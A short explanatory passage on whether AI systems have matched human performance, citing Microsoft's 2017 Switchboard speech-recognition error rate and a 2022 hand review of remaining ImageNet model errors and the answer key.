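Some overturned claims may since have come true. In August 2017, about five months after IBM published its human error rates, Microsoft reported a new system that got 5.1% of the words wrong on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. On ImageNet, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found in *When does dough become a bagel?* that the best models had passed 97% when several labels were allowed per image, about the score of the best person two years earlier. They reviewed the remaining errors by hand and found that nearly half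 were not errors, while about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. Correcting the answer key would raise the models' scores, but it might also raise the people's scores, so the people's answers would have to be marked again before anyone could say who was ahead.
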